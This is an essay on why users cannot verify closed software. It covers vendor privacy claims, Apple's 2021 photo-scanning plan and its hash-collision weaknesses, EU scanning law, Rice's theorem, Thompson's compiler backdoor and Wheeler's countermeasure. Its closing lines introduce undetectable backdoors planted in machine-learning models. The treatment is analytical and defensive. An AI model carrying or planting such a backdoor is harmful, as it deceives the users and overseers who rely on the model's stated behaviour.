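# Verifying Closed Software: Why Users Must Trust a Vendor's Claims About What Its Systems Do

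## What a user would need to check, and why the user cannot

Closed-source software is distributed only in machine-readable form, without the source code its programmers wrote. Most phone apps are closed-source, and so are most of the online services behind them. The public learns about these systems largely from the vendor, the company that makes or runs them. Verifying such software means finding evidence, beyond the vendor's word, that it does what the vendor claims. Security researchers, auditors, regulators and courts each do some of this work, using methods that range from reverse engineering to mathematical proof, but no single method can check everything a vendor claims.

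Google Messages, the default texting app on most Android phones, has a Scam Detection feature that warns users about texts that look like fraud. In its announcement, *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, Google promised "all message processing remaining on-device", meaning on the user's phone and not on Google's computers. The feature is on by default and checks only conversations with people who aren't in the user's contacts. If the user reports a conversation, the sender's details and recent messages go to Google and to mobile carriers. All of this may well be accurate, but a user would hardly know how to start checking it.

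### What reaches the phone

Programmers write source code, which a trained reader can follow. A compiler turns it into a compiled program, or binary, which is a long run of processor instructions with most of the names and all of the explanatory comments removed. The phone receives only the binary. Specialists can reverse engineer it, working backwards to learn what the program does, but this is slow. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a study of Apple's cloud AI service, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) complained that the binaries stay opaque even though Apple publishes specifications. The builds are also not reproducible, so an outsider cannot compile the source code and get the same file, byte for byte.

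A feature that uses AI also needs model weights, which are numbers set during training, often millions or billions of them. These numbers determine how the program scores a message. Even an expert learns little by reading them, and mostly has to run the model and see what it flags. Many apps also depend on servers, computers in the vendor's data centres that the app contacts over the internet. An update can replace the program, the weights or the settings, often overnight and without any action by the user.

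### The six claims

Google's promise about messages staying on the phone depends on all of these parts. It is really six claims.

1. The code does what the vendor says. Some routine in the app scores incoming messages, and no routine sends their text anywhere without the user's consent. The negative half is much the harder to confirm, since an examiner has to rule out every path by which text might leave.

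2. This code is what runs on my device. When an earlier spam filter came to Google Messages, Android Police (2018) found the option on one phone and not on others, and the switch appeared to sit on Google's servers. What an expert learns from her own phone applies to someone else's only if both run the same thing with the same settings.

3. The data and lists it uses are what the vendor says. A scam filter depends on the examples that went into its training, and other filters depend on lists of blocked numbers or image fingerprints. Identical code with a different list looks for something different. WhatsApp's Scam Alert, as Meta (2026) describes it, even downloads its model separately from the app.

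4. The servers do what the vendor says. The Stack, a technology news site, noticed a statement by Google that it "may also ephemerally process the contents of unencrypted messages" to detect spam and to train its models. Google told the site that only messages flagged by users went to its servers for training. That answer, as reported, deals with training and leaves the detection half of the statement less clear. In any case no user can look at the servers and see.

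5. The people involved do what the vendor says. On its help pages Google tells users that employees and contractors may review what they report. A spam report carries the last ten incoming messages, and in a group chat these may include messages from people who had nothing to do with the spam, along with their names and phone numbers.

6. None of this will change with the next update. In 2018, according to a Google support page that Android Police found, the spam filter sent Google some information about incoming messages, such as the sender's number, but not the text. Later came the on-device model, and after that, in Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a newer Gemini model for recent flagship phones in three countries. These may all have been improvements. Each one also left any earlier examination describing a product that had changed.

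One of these claims can be false while the others are true. A user who read all of the app's code and understood it correctly would still not know what a contractor does with a reported conversation.

### What a copy in hand is worth

An on-device program is easier to examine because the examiner has the program itself. She can keep a copy and compare its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the copy other people received. She can test the program on thousands of inputs she chooses without the vendor knowing. She can also monitor what the phone sends while the program runs, disassemble the binary, and compare last month's version with this month's to see what an update changed.

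These checks are difficult. Apps usually encrypt their traffic, phone makers restrict what owners can inspect, and an app that sends no message text for a week may contain code that waits for a signal from the server before sending it. But the user still has the evidence and can keep examining it.

An examiner of a server-side system has no copy of the software to inspect. She can only send requests and read the replies, so every test is a black-box test. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), a study of AI referrals to local providers such as doctors, shows how little a reply can reveal. The same model answered the same question with a real referral or an invented one depending on a search setting on the server, so a test of its accuracy measured only one configuration. The invented referral carried no sign of being invented.

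Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that ordinary cloud AI services are harder to verify than devices. If such a service promises not to log certain data, Apple writes, there is "generally no way for security researchers to verify this promise". When the paper was written, phones also had no widely deployed way to confirm which software a server was running or to detect that it had changed. Administrators can generally get privileged access during an outage, and limits on that access are very hard to enforce while they are using it. On devices, Apple argues, users are in control and researchers can inspect both hardware and software.

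Apple had an interest in drawing a sharp contrast between devices and ordinary cloud services, because it sells the devices and the post introduced a cloud service meant to avoid these weaknesses. The word "control" also overstates a user's power over a phone whose maker largely decides what software it will run. Still, Apple operates ordinary cloud services itself, and its description concedes a good deal about their weaknesses.

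### Why vendors keep systems closed

The most familiar reason for keeping code and weights secret is commercial. They are expensive to produce, and a rival who could read them could copy them. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, expect some AI providers to resist revealing even partial information about how their models generate text, because competitors can use it. The risk of copying is a fair reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to refuse access to an examiner who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

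The case for secrecy is stronger for filters. A fraudster with a copy of a scam filter can reword a message until it passes, then send it to a million people. This argument is somewhat weaker once the filter is on everyone's phone, because the fraudster then has a copy too. Meta chose to publish the weights of its scam model and invite reports of ways around it.

Vendors also cite security as a reason to withhold source code, because it helps attackers find flaws. But it also helps defenders find them, and cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security clearly justifies hiding keys and flaws the vendor hasn't yet fixed, but it is a much weaker reason to hide a whole design.

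Some of the evidence a user would need is other people's private information. The best evidence of what a scam-detection model learned would be its training data, which for Google Messages includes conversations users have reported, along with strangers' phone numbers. Publishing those conversations to prove the vendor's good faith would harm the people its promise was meant to protect.

Checking is hardest when the material is illegal to possess. Filters for known images of child sexual abuse compare a user's pictures with a list of fingerprints, and Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone depended on such a list. Someone has to compare the list with the original images to check that it contains only what it should, but in most countries an ordinary researcher who kept those images would be committing a crime, even under a confidentiality agreement. Only a few bodies have the legal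 authority to examine the images, so everyone else has to rely on them.

Each reason justifies withholding only certain parts of a system. Privacy justifies closed training data but has little bearing on closed code. The law on illegal images restricts who may examine a list, but it doesn't justify withholding the program that uses the list. A vendor with something to hide can still cite any of these reasons, and outsiders can't tell its refusal from an honest vendor's.

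### Why reputation does not fill the gap

People often rely on a seller's reputation when they buy things they cannot inspect, and economists have studied when this works. A buyer can judge a search good, such as clothes, before paying, and an experience good, such as wine, after consuming it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use. Car repair is the usual example, because even when the car runs again, the owner does not know whether it needed the new part. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, list the provision of software among the prime examples.

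They also separate two meanings of the term. In the first, buyers can tell how well the product serves them but not whether they needed that much of it, as with the car. In the second, buyers know exactly what they want but never observe whether they got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls products whose attributes stay hidden even after consumption "label credence goods". A privacy promise fits this second meaning closely, because a phone that secretly copies messages to a server shows its user the same screen and warnings as one that keeps them on the device.

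A provider can also overcharge customers without their noticing. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a fragment of text, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. In an example from Artola Velasco and colleagues, a model produces "Damascus" as two tokens and the provider bills for four. The customer sees the same word either way, so they cannot know, let alone prove, that the bill is wrong.

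Reputation can discipline sellers through lost business only if customers find out that they have reason to be dissatisfied. According to Chiu and Karni (2020) in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Darby and Karni thought a lasting "client relationship" might restrain fraud, because a dissatisfied customer leaves and tells others.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the effect of reputation in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive service but did not know which. The seller knew, and chose what to provide and what to charge. In some versions, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Where buyers had no other protection, being recognisable brought sellers more trade but did not reduce how often they provided too little. Buyers may have become too trusting. Earlier experiments with experience goods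 had found large effects of reputation, probably because buyers in those experiments always found out when they had been cheated, while here they might not.

Results from real markets are similar. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a study in which an undercover customer took a car to garages, sometimes claiming to be new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and sometimes claiming to be about to leave. The prospect of repeat business made no difference to the quality of the repairs, but it cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The garages competed on the part of the service the customer could see. Across the literature, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer find no systematic effect of reputation on fraud. There are exceptions, such as *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015), a study of German garages that linked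 low concern for reputation with more overcharging.

In the least protected version of the laboratory market, 27% of sellers provided the right service in all 16 rounds, so it would be wrong to conclude that unwatched vendors usually cheat. For the other sellers, the most effective safeguard was liability, a rule that required them to provide a service good enough for the buyer's need. The experimenters could impose that rule because they knew what each buyer needed and received. A court has to establish both facts, and with closed software it faces the same difficulty as the user.

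Meta has claimed since at least 2016 that WhatsApp, which it owns, has end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the sender and recipient can read a message. In January 2026 an international group of plaintiffs sued, alleging that Meta's privacy claims are false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawsuit Claims Meta Can See WhatsApp Chats in Breach of Privacy* (2026). Texas sued in May, according to Ars Technica's *Texas AG sues Meta over claims that WhatsApp doesn't provide end-to-end encryption* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, in Cryptography Engineering's *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise*, called the idea that the app lacks encryption "a pretty wild allegation". He also noted that WhatsApp's code is not open source, from which 9to5Mac concluded that independent researchers cannot verify how the encryption works. This is true of ordinary users but too strong for researchers,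 since anyone can take the compiled app apart. More than three billion people use WhatsApp, and they cannot tell from using it who is right.

### Honesty and competence

A vendor can also believe its promise to users and still break it. Most of the examples in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* are of this kind: a new version of a service starts logging sensitive data by accident, or an administrator trying to rescue a failing server copies users' files along with everything else. Making a claim without checking it falls somewhere between lying and honest error. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review models of sellers who recommend something without making the effort to diagnose the problem properly, and a company that declares its logs free of personal data without having searched them is doing much the same.

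Trusting a vendor therefore means trusting both its honesty and its knowledge of its own systems, and evidence of one may reveal little about the other. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified under oath to two US Senate committees that the company does "not see any of the content in WhatsApp". An oath gives a witness a strong reason not to lie, but it does not improve his knowledge of what several thousand engineers have built. Technical tests have the opposite limitation. An examiner who catches message text leaving a phone has refuted the vendor's claim, but usually cannot tell from the traffic whether she has found a deception or a bug. The difference matters to users because a bug calls for a repair and perhaps a harder look at the vendor's testing, while a deception is a reason to doubt everything else the vendor has told them, including the claims nobody can check.

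## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known images of child sexual abuse before sending them to iCloud Photos, its online photo library. Other companies already ran such checks on their own servers, but Apple planned to run part of the check on the phone, which is called client-side scanning. Apple therefore had to persuade owners that a closed program with a secret list would look only for these images. Apple never released the system, but it published a detailed account of how outsiders could check it, which security researchers examined closely.

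Apple (2021) gave the account in *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features*. A threat model sets out how a system might be abused or fail, and what its designers have done about each possibility. Apple calls the images CSAM, short for child sexual abuse material.

### From photo to report

The scan starts with a perceptual hash, a fingerprint designed to stay the same when an image is resized or slightly altered. Apple's version, NeuralHash, tests whether two files show the same picture and does not classify what the picture shows. Apple did not train it on abuse images, and it would have missed a newly taken one.

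Apple had no abuse images to hash. It wrote that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only non-governmental organisation that may legally hold them in the United States. NCMEC would therefore hash its own collection, and at least one child-safety organisation in another country would do the same. Apple would keep only the hashes that both had supplied, encrypt the resulting database and build it into the phone's operating system.

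Whenever the phone uploaded a photo to iCloud Photos, it would hash the photo and compare the hash with the encrypted database. The phone could not read the result. It would encrypt the result and a "visual derivative" of the photo, such as a low-resolution copy, in a packet called a safety voucher, and upload the voucher with the photo. Every uploaded photo would get a voucher, whether it matched or not.

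Apple's servers could not open any of these vouchers until an account passed a threshold of matches, which Apple expected to set at 30. The plan relied on threshold secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that anyone with enough pieces can rebuild it, but anyone with even one too few learns nothing about it. The technique is based on geometry, where two points determine a straight line but a single point could lie on any number of lines. Curves of higher degree take more points to determine, and each matching photo would give the server one more point.

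Apple could learn something about an account's owner just from knowing that the account had, say, four matches. To prevent this, phones would sometimes replace a real voucher with a dummy that contained only noise. Below the threshold, the servers could not tell dummies from true matches, so they could not count the true matches.

Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could open the vouchers for the matching photos and no others. They would then compare the visual derivatives with the known images using a second perceptual hash, independent of NeuralHash. If this hash also matched, Apple's reviewers would look at the derivatives before any report was sent. A reviewer who saw abuse images would disable the account and report its owner to NCMEC, which works with the police.

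Someone with 29 listed images would have escaped notice. So would anyone who switched iCloud Photos off, because the phone would then hash nothing.

### Apple's case

Apple's stated standard was that a user "need not trust Apple" to be confident that the system worked as advertised. The user also should not have to trust any other single organisation, or even several organisations colluding under one government.

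The two-country rule was the list's main protection. Apple openly assumed that a child-safety organisation might submit an innocent image, by mistake or because a government had forced it to. Apple would leave such an image off the list unless an organisation under a different government had also submitted it.

To stop anyone from changing the list quietly, Apple would ship it only inside the operating system. All users worldwide get the same signed operating system, so Apple could not give a dissident's phone a special list. Apple would also publish a root hash, which is a cryptographic hash of the whole encrypted database, for each version. Owners could compare it with the root hash shown in their phone's settings.

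An outside auditor could then check that the published number came from the child-safety organisations' lists. Each organisation would confirm what it had sent to Apple, without handing over any images or raw hashes. In a secure room on its premises, Apple would prove to the auditor that it had combined and encrypted the lists correctly, with nothing added or removed. The organisations could carry out this audit too.

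Apple relied on reverse engineering by outside researchers to verify its claims about everything that ran on the phone. In its discussion of photo scanning, Apple describes a claim as "subject to code inspection by security researchers" five times. Researchers could check, for example, that the program compared photos only with this database and that the vouchers held nothing beyond what Apple had described.

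Human review was the last safeguard. If a government got a political image onto the list, the matches would go to a reviewer instructed to report only CSAM, who would pass the case to Apple's engineers instead of reporting it. The government would have to coerce the reviewers as well. Apple promised to refuse any request to add other images or to report people for them.

This goes further than most privacy promises. It covers the code, the copy on the phone, the list, the staff and future changes, and it handles the servers unusually well. Because the phone does the encrypting, an examiner who understood the phone's code would know what the servers could open without seeing them. That holds only up to the threshold, since the second hash and the review would both take place inside Apple.

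### How a threshold of 30 protects an innocent account

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found three false positives against NCMEC's list. It found none in a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography. Apple then set a threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. To calculate it, Apple assumed one false match per million photos, a much higher rate than in its tests, and assumed that every photo library was larger than any customer's actual library.

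Apple did not give the size of this imaginary library. Eric Rescorla of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, noted in *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork, that the size can be calculated from the published figures. He did not do the calculation himself.

The tool for the job is the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of seeing a certain number of rare, independent events. If a library holds N photos and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches is λ = N ÷ 1,000,000. The chance of exactly k false matches is

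P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Summed over 30 or more matches, this chance equals one in a trillion when λ ≈ 5.8. The library can therefore hold roughly 5.8 million photos. (Apple also writes that an account must exceed the threshold. If that means 31 matches, the figure rises to about 6.2 million.) Someone who took a photo every minute, day and night, would need eleven years to fill such a library. Among a billion accounts of that size, an average of 0.001 would be wrongly flagged.

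| False matches per photo | Photos in the library | Expected false matches | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million (assumed) | 20,000 | 0.02 | about 4 × 10⁻⁸⁴ |
| 1 in 1 million (assumed) | 5.8 million | 5.8 | about 10⁻¹² |
| 3 in 100 million (measured) | 5.8 million | 0.17 | about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶ |

A figure like 10⁻⁸⁴ can't be taken literally, because long before the odds get that small, something the formula leaves out will matter more than anything in it. The formula treats false matches as independent, but people often take several nearly identical photos of the same scene. If all photos came in bursts of ten near-copies, and a false match on one meant a false match on all ten, three falsely matched bursts would be enough to flag an account. At Apple's assumed rate, an ordinary library of 20,000 photos would then have about a one in 750 million chance of being wrongly flagged,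 more than a thousand times the target. At the rate Apple measured, the same library would be within the target. Real libraries are less regular, so this example doesn't estimate the true risk, but it shows that the one-in-a-trillion figure depends heavily on independence, which Apple did not discuss.

The safety margin is also somewhat smaller than Apple claimed. Apple called its assumed error rate "two orders of magnitude" more conservative than the measured rate, which would mean a factor of 100, but the assumed rate of one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate of three in 100 million. The pornography test was too small to add much evidence. If the true error rate for such pictures were six in a million, a test of 500,000 would still find no errors about one time in twenty.

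The other assumption is that nobody is trying to cause a match. Rescorla thought Apple's procedure was fairly reasonable for accidental matches but useless against an attacker. Someone who knew the hash of a listed image could make an innocent-looking picture with the same hash. They could then try to get thirty such pictures into another person's library, and the resulting matches would not be independent errors.

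Outsiders could not repeat the test because it requires NCMEC's hashes, which are secret, and Apple did not identify the 100 million photographs it used. Anyone can check the arithmetic that derives the threshold from the error rate, but the error rate itself came from Apple.

### Who checks the list

Apple's audit would have shown that the database came only from the organisations' lists, but it could not have shown that every image on those lists was illegal. Rescorla argued that the two-country rule established only that child-safety organisations in two countries were willing to list an image. Two governments could agree to put each other's unwanted images on their lists, either once or under a standing arrangement like the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. An honest auditor would then have correctly certified that the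 database contained only images found on both lists.

Rescorla also wanted to know which organisation outside the United States Apple had in mind. The strength of the rule depends on how independent that second organisation is. He was also surprised that an auditor had to visit Apple, since a zero-knowledge proof might let anyone check how the list was built without seeing its contents. Cryptographers have since worked on such proofs, but a proof that Apple assembled the list correctly would not show what the organisations put on it.

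Two months after Apple's announcement, fourteen security researchers published a report on the wider problem of client-side scanning. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, software and people able to break a system's security. Client-side scanning adds the organisations that compile the list to every phone owner's trusted computing base. If scanning became common, states would have an enormous incentive to infiltrate those organisations or hack their computers, especially if the list were secret. The researchers cite Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments around the world and that American and German intelligence secretly owned for decades.

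Apple replied to these objections that a human reviewer who saw a photo of a demonstration would not report its owner, however the photo had got onto the list. Human review is a real obstacle to abuse, but users must trust the reviewers, who work for Apple, and whoever instructs them. Apple's promise to refuse government requests has the same weakness. Users might reasonably believe both promises, but they could not check them, and Apple had set out to build a system that users would not have to take on trust. Reviewers can also be overworked and make mistakes.

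A single worldwide list would not guarantee the same treatment everywhere. Rescorla pointed out that Apple could put every country's hashes into the shared database and then filter the matches by country on its servers. The second hash would make this easy, since Apple could compare a user's vouchers with a separate list for that user's country. Every phone would still show the same root hash, and the system would still pass the audit.

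The second hash protected innocent people from forged matches, but only if it stayed secret, because an attacker who knew both hashes might be able to make a picture that falsely matched on both. Apple therefore had to run this check where outsiders could not observe it, on the same servers where a government would want to add a filter.

### A phone that vouches for itself

Auditors confirm that the database with a certain root hash is sound, Apple publishes that hash, and users check that their phone displays the same one. Rescorla called this logic sound in general but doubted that it gave much assurance in practice, because the phone itself computes the hash it displays. A tampered phone could use one database and display the hash of another.

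Apple answered that researchers could inspect the code that calculates the hash. But they would be inspecting the copy they had obtained, and a targeted user wants to know what code is on her own phone. She can't rely on what her phone reports, because a compromised phone can misreport its software as easily as its database. Even reading the storage directly might not reveal the real code, because a modern flash drive has its own processor that controls what data it returns.

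This has happened to other products. Abelson and colleagues describe how French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a messaging service popular with drug dealers, by subverting its update server and sending users a doctored version of the app. The insecure version came from the same source as the secure one it replaced.

Inspection was also harder than Apple made it sound. Most of iOS is closed-source, so researchers would have had to reverse engineer it. When Rescorla wrote, Apple had not published NeuralHash, which researchers needed to confirm that the system behaved as described. A dishonest version might, for example, read a different part of the database depending on the country the phone was in. He added that Apple had never been very enthusiastic about outsiders studying its software. He concluded that calling the system independently verifiable was close to a category error, because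 Apple's hardware and software are both closed. Buyers already trust Apple, so he saw little use in making one component checkable.

He is more convincing than Apple about changes to one person's phone, but he gives Apple too little credit on changes that affect everybody. If Apple had altered the list or the matching code for all its customers, it would have left the evidence on hundreds of millions of phones. The root hash would have made such a change risky to attempt in secret, but it would have done little for a journalist whose phone alone received a different list or different code.

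### The extraction of NeuralHash

Researchers soon inspected the code. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted a version of NeuralHash that was already in iOS and published it in a form that others could run. Within a day, people were posting pairs of unrelated images with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one, and that its servers would check matches with a second hash.

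The colliding images showed that the error rate of three in 100 million covered only accidental matches, since anyone with the program could produce matches deliberately. To frame an iPhone owner, an attacker would still have needed the hash of an image on the secret list, thirty forgeries in the victim's library, a way past the second hash, and a reviewer who mistook the pictures for abuse.

The extraction also supported part of Apple's case by showing that outsiders could get at the code on the phone. But, as with a scam filter on the phone, the same access helped people who wanted to forge a match or avoid one. Abelson and colleagues cite this danger as an argument against client-side scanning in general.

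### The pressure to scan for more

When critics asked what else the phone might scan, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the check was part of storing images in iCloud and did not touch pictures in messages or other apps. Rescorla considered this the wrong standard because it described only the current design, and critics were worried about how Apple might change it. Apple's reviewers would see only the small copy inside a voucher, so the system had no technical need for the photo to be in iCloud. Apple could extend the check to every photo on the phone without much trouble. It could probably also reach many images inside other companies' apps, because those apps often use Apple's own software to display pictures.

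A change in policy could extend such a scan beyond abuse images, and a software update could extend it beyond still pictures. Abelson and colleagues wrote that the EU, Britain and Australia already had laws that could force companies to repurpose existing scanning systems. The EU had also raised terrorism and organised crime as possible targets. Apple could promise to refuse, but auditing the current list can't show what a parliament will require in five years.

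The report strongly criticizes the whole approach, which its fourteen signatories liken to wiretapping everyone at once. They are less critical of the engineering, writing that Apple used some of the best people in security and cryptography but still did not arrive at a secure and trustworthy design. Their judgement is not neutral, since they would have preferred that nobody build such a system. But it fits the details of the case. The cryptography held up well, and the difficulties came from the list, the phone and the law.

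### Why Apple gave it up

Apple postponed the system in September 2021, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups and researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022. Erik Neuenschwander, then its director of user privacy and child safety, explained the decision in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, which *Wired* published in August 2023. He did not say that the error calculation had been wrong. He argued that scanning everyone's privately stored iCloud data would create new vulnerabilities for data thieves to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content would open the door to bulk surveillance. Apple's critics had been making the surveillance argument for two years.

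Apple kept another feature from the same announcement, Communication Safety, which uses a program on a child's phone to recognise sexually explicit pictures in Messages and warn the child before the picture opens. Apple wrote that it learns nothing about these pictures or warnings. The feature needs no secret list and reports nobody to the police. If the program flags a harmless picture, the child sees a needless warning. In the original plan for children under 13, a parent might also be notified, but could look at the picture and see the mistake. An examiner could disprove Apple's central promise by finding that the phone sent Apple a record of the warnings. On-device scanning is much easier to check, and its mistakes are much less dangerous, when the result stays on the device.

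### Where scanning on devices stands in late 2026

European governments remained interested in scanning on users' devices after Apple lost interest. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse online, which its opponents call "Chat Control". The draft included client-side scanning as a way to reach end-to-end encrypted messages, according to Rudl (2026), *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, on the German news site netzpolitik.org. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states did too after years of argument. According to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*, Denmark tried in 2025 to revive compulsory scanning, even for encrypted services, but gave up that autumn. Since then the member states have favoured letting companies scan voluntarily.

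Voluntary scanning already has a temporary legal basis in rules the EU adopted in July 2026, which run until 3 April 2028. They do not cover end-to-end encrypted messages. They replaced rules that expired in April 2026 after Parliament refused to extend them. According to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), the member states accepted the exclusion of encrypted messages only for the temporary rules and kept their position on the permanent law open.

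The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) also calls on companies that scan to publish yearly reports with the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology they use. Apple offered one test on one collection of photographs, so regular figures from systems in use would be an improvement, although the companies will still be reporting on themselves.

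Accounts differ on how the permanent law would treat encryption. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a June note from the Council's presidency to member states' ambassadors, says that encrypted communications fall within the law's scope, but that the law would not require companies to decrypt anything or create access to end-to-end encrypted data. The anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have provisionally excluded encrypted content. Both can be right if encrypted services must do things such as assess risks but do not have to open messages. Neither account settles what a company may do voluntarily, such as scanning on the phone, which needs no order to decrypt anything.

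That gap became important at the start of December. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, to drop the explicit protection of end-to-end encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) by Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law.

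Supporters of scanning point to the abuse it uncovers. According to the anoni.net community, the Internet Watch Foundation, which compiles a list of known images in Britain, has called matching known images effective, privacy-preserving and already in use. A coalition of child-rights groups wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. At least nine member states want voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would allow searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance by a judge.

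A system that detects known images is easier to verify than one that detects new material. Most of Apple's safeguards depended on a fixed list, which two organisations could supply, an auditor could trace and a root hash could identify. Detecting new images or grooming requires a trained model instead. Outsiders could still compare copies of the model, but they would have no list showing what the model would flag, and detection would involve judgement rather than checking whether two pictures were the same.

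Negotiators had hoped to finish on 8 December 2026, but on 2 December Reuter described that as far from certain. If they fail, the temporary rules, which exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

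## What theory proves about inspecting programs and questioning them from outside

Apple expected researchers to confirm what its photo scanner did by inspecting the program on the phone. When a system runs on a vendor's servers, outsiders can only ask it questions and study the answers. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved that both methods have limits, however skilled the examiner. But each proof depends on assumptions, and an examiner who can change one of them can sometimes do much better.

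### Rice's theorem

Nobody can build a tool that reads any app and always reports correctly whether it ever sends message text off the phone. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it.

If a perfect tool could tell whether any app ever sends message text to a server, it could also tell whether any calculation ever finishes. A small app could run the calculation in a sealed simulation, ignore the result, and then send a message to a server. The app would send the message only if the calculation finished, so checking the app with the tool would show whether it does. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell this for every calculation, so the perfect tool cannot exist.

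Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program. In 2009 a research team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with roughly 8,700 lines of C code, behaves as its specification requires. Such proofs take years and need a precise specification. To write one for a texting app, someone would first have to decide whether a summary of a message, or a score calculated from it, counts as message text.

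A tool can also handle every program if it can stop without reaching an answer. Such a tool approves a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and rejects everything else, including some harmless programs. Linux uses one to check small add-on programs that run inside its core, and rejects any that the tool cannot confirm will finish and stay within their permitted memory.

A designer can go further and leave a capability out of the programming language. If the language for a scam-scoring routine has no command that reaches the network, no routine written in it can send a message. The examiner then has to check only the surrounding program.

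The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real phone has a finite number of states, so a checker could in principle go through them all, but for a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 20 billion digits.

A vendor therefore can't cite Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could ever check its app. The vendor decides how to write the app and can make it much easier or harder to check.

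### Thompson's compiler

The seL4 proof originally covered the C source code and assumed that the compiler translated it faithfully, though later work extended the proof to the binary. A compiler can violate that assumption without leaving any trace in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), using the Unix C compiler to demonstrate.

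Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version of the compiler translates the source code of the next. Thompson first altered the compiler's source so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password of his own. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that detected when the compiler was compiling itself and inserted both alterations into the new copy. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but the installed compiler still inserted the alterations into every new compiler it built and his password into every login program it compiled.

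Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He could have hidden the same trick in any program that handles other programs, or even in a processor's microcode, where it would be harder to detect. A vendor that publishes all its source code therefore has not shown what its binary does, and if someone has tampered with its compiler, the vendor might not know either.

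In his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, David A. Wheeler found a way to check whether a compiler matches its source code. The examiner needs a second, independent compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler has compiled itself, the test has three steps.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its bytes differ from the suspect's, because two compilers translate the same source differently, but it should do the same job.
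2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

The files are identical if the suspect compiler is unaltered, because two compilers that do the same job have translated the same source. They differ if it contains Thompson's alterations, because the first two steps did not use the suspect compiler.

Wheeler proved formally that the method works and ran it on four compilers. These included GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and a small one for which he had a deliberately corrupted version. The proof assumes that the compiler always produces the same output from the same input, and that the second compiler contains nothing that interferes with the test. The second compiler doesn't otherwise have to be trustworthy. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers without knowing which second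 compiler the examiner will choose.

Passing Wheeler's test shows only that the source and the binary match, so someone still has to read the source. In 2016, programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly adding usage-reporting calls to the programs it compiled, and Wheeler notes that his test would not typically catch this. Outsiders can't use the test on closed software because they lack the source code, but an auditor with inside access could if the vendor's builds are reproducible. Hardware is harder to check, because comparing a finished chip with its design takes far more work than comparing two files.

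### Backdoors in learned models

Wheeler could compare a binary with its source because a source existed. Nobody writes the weights of an AI model, so an examiner has no source to compare them with. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest vendor could exploit this to plant a backdoor.

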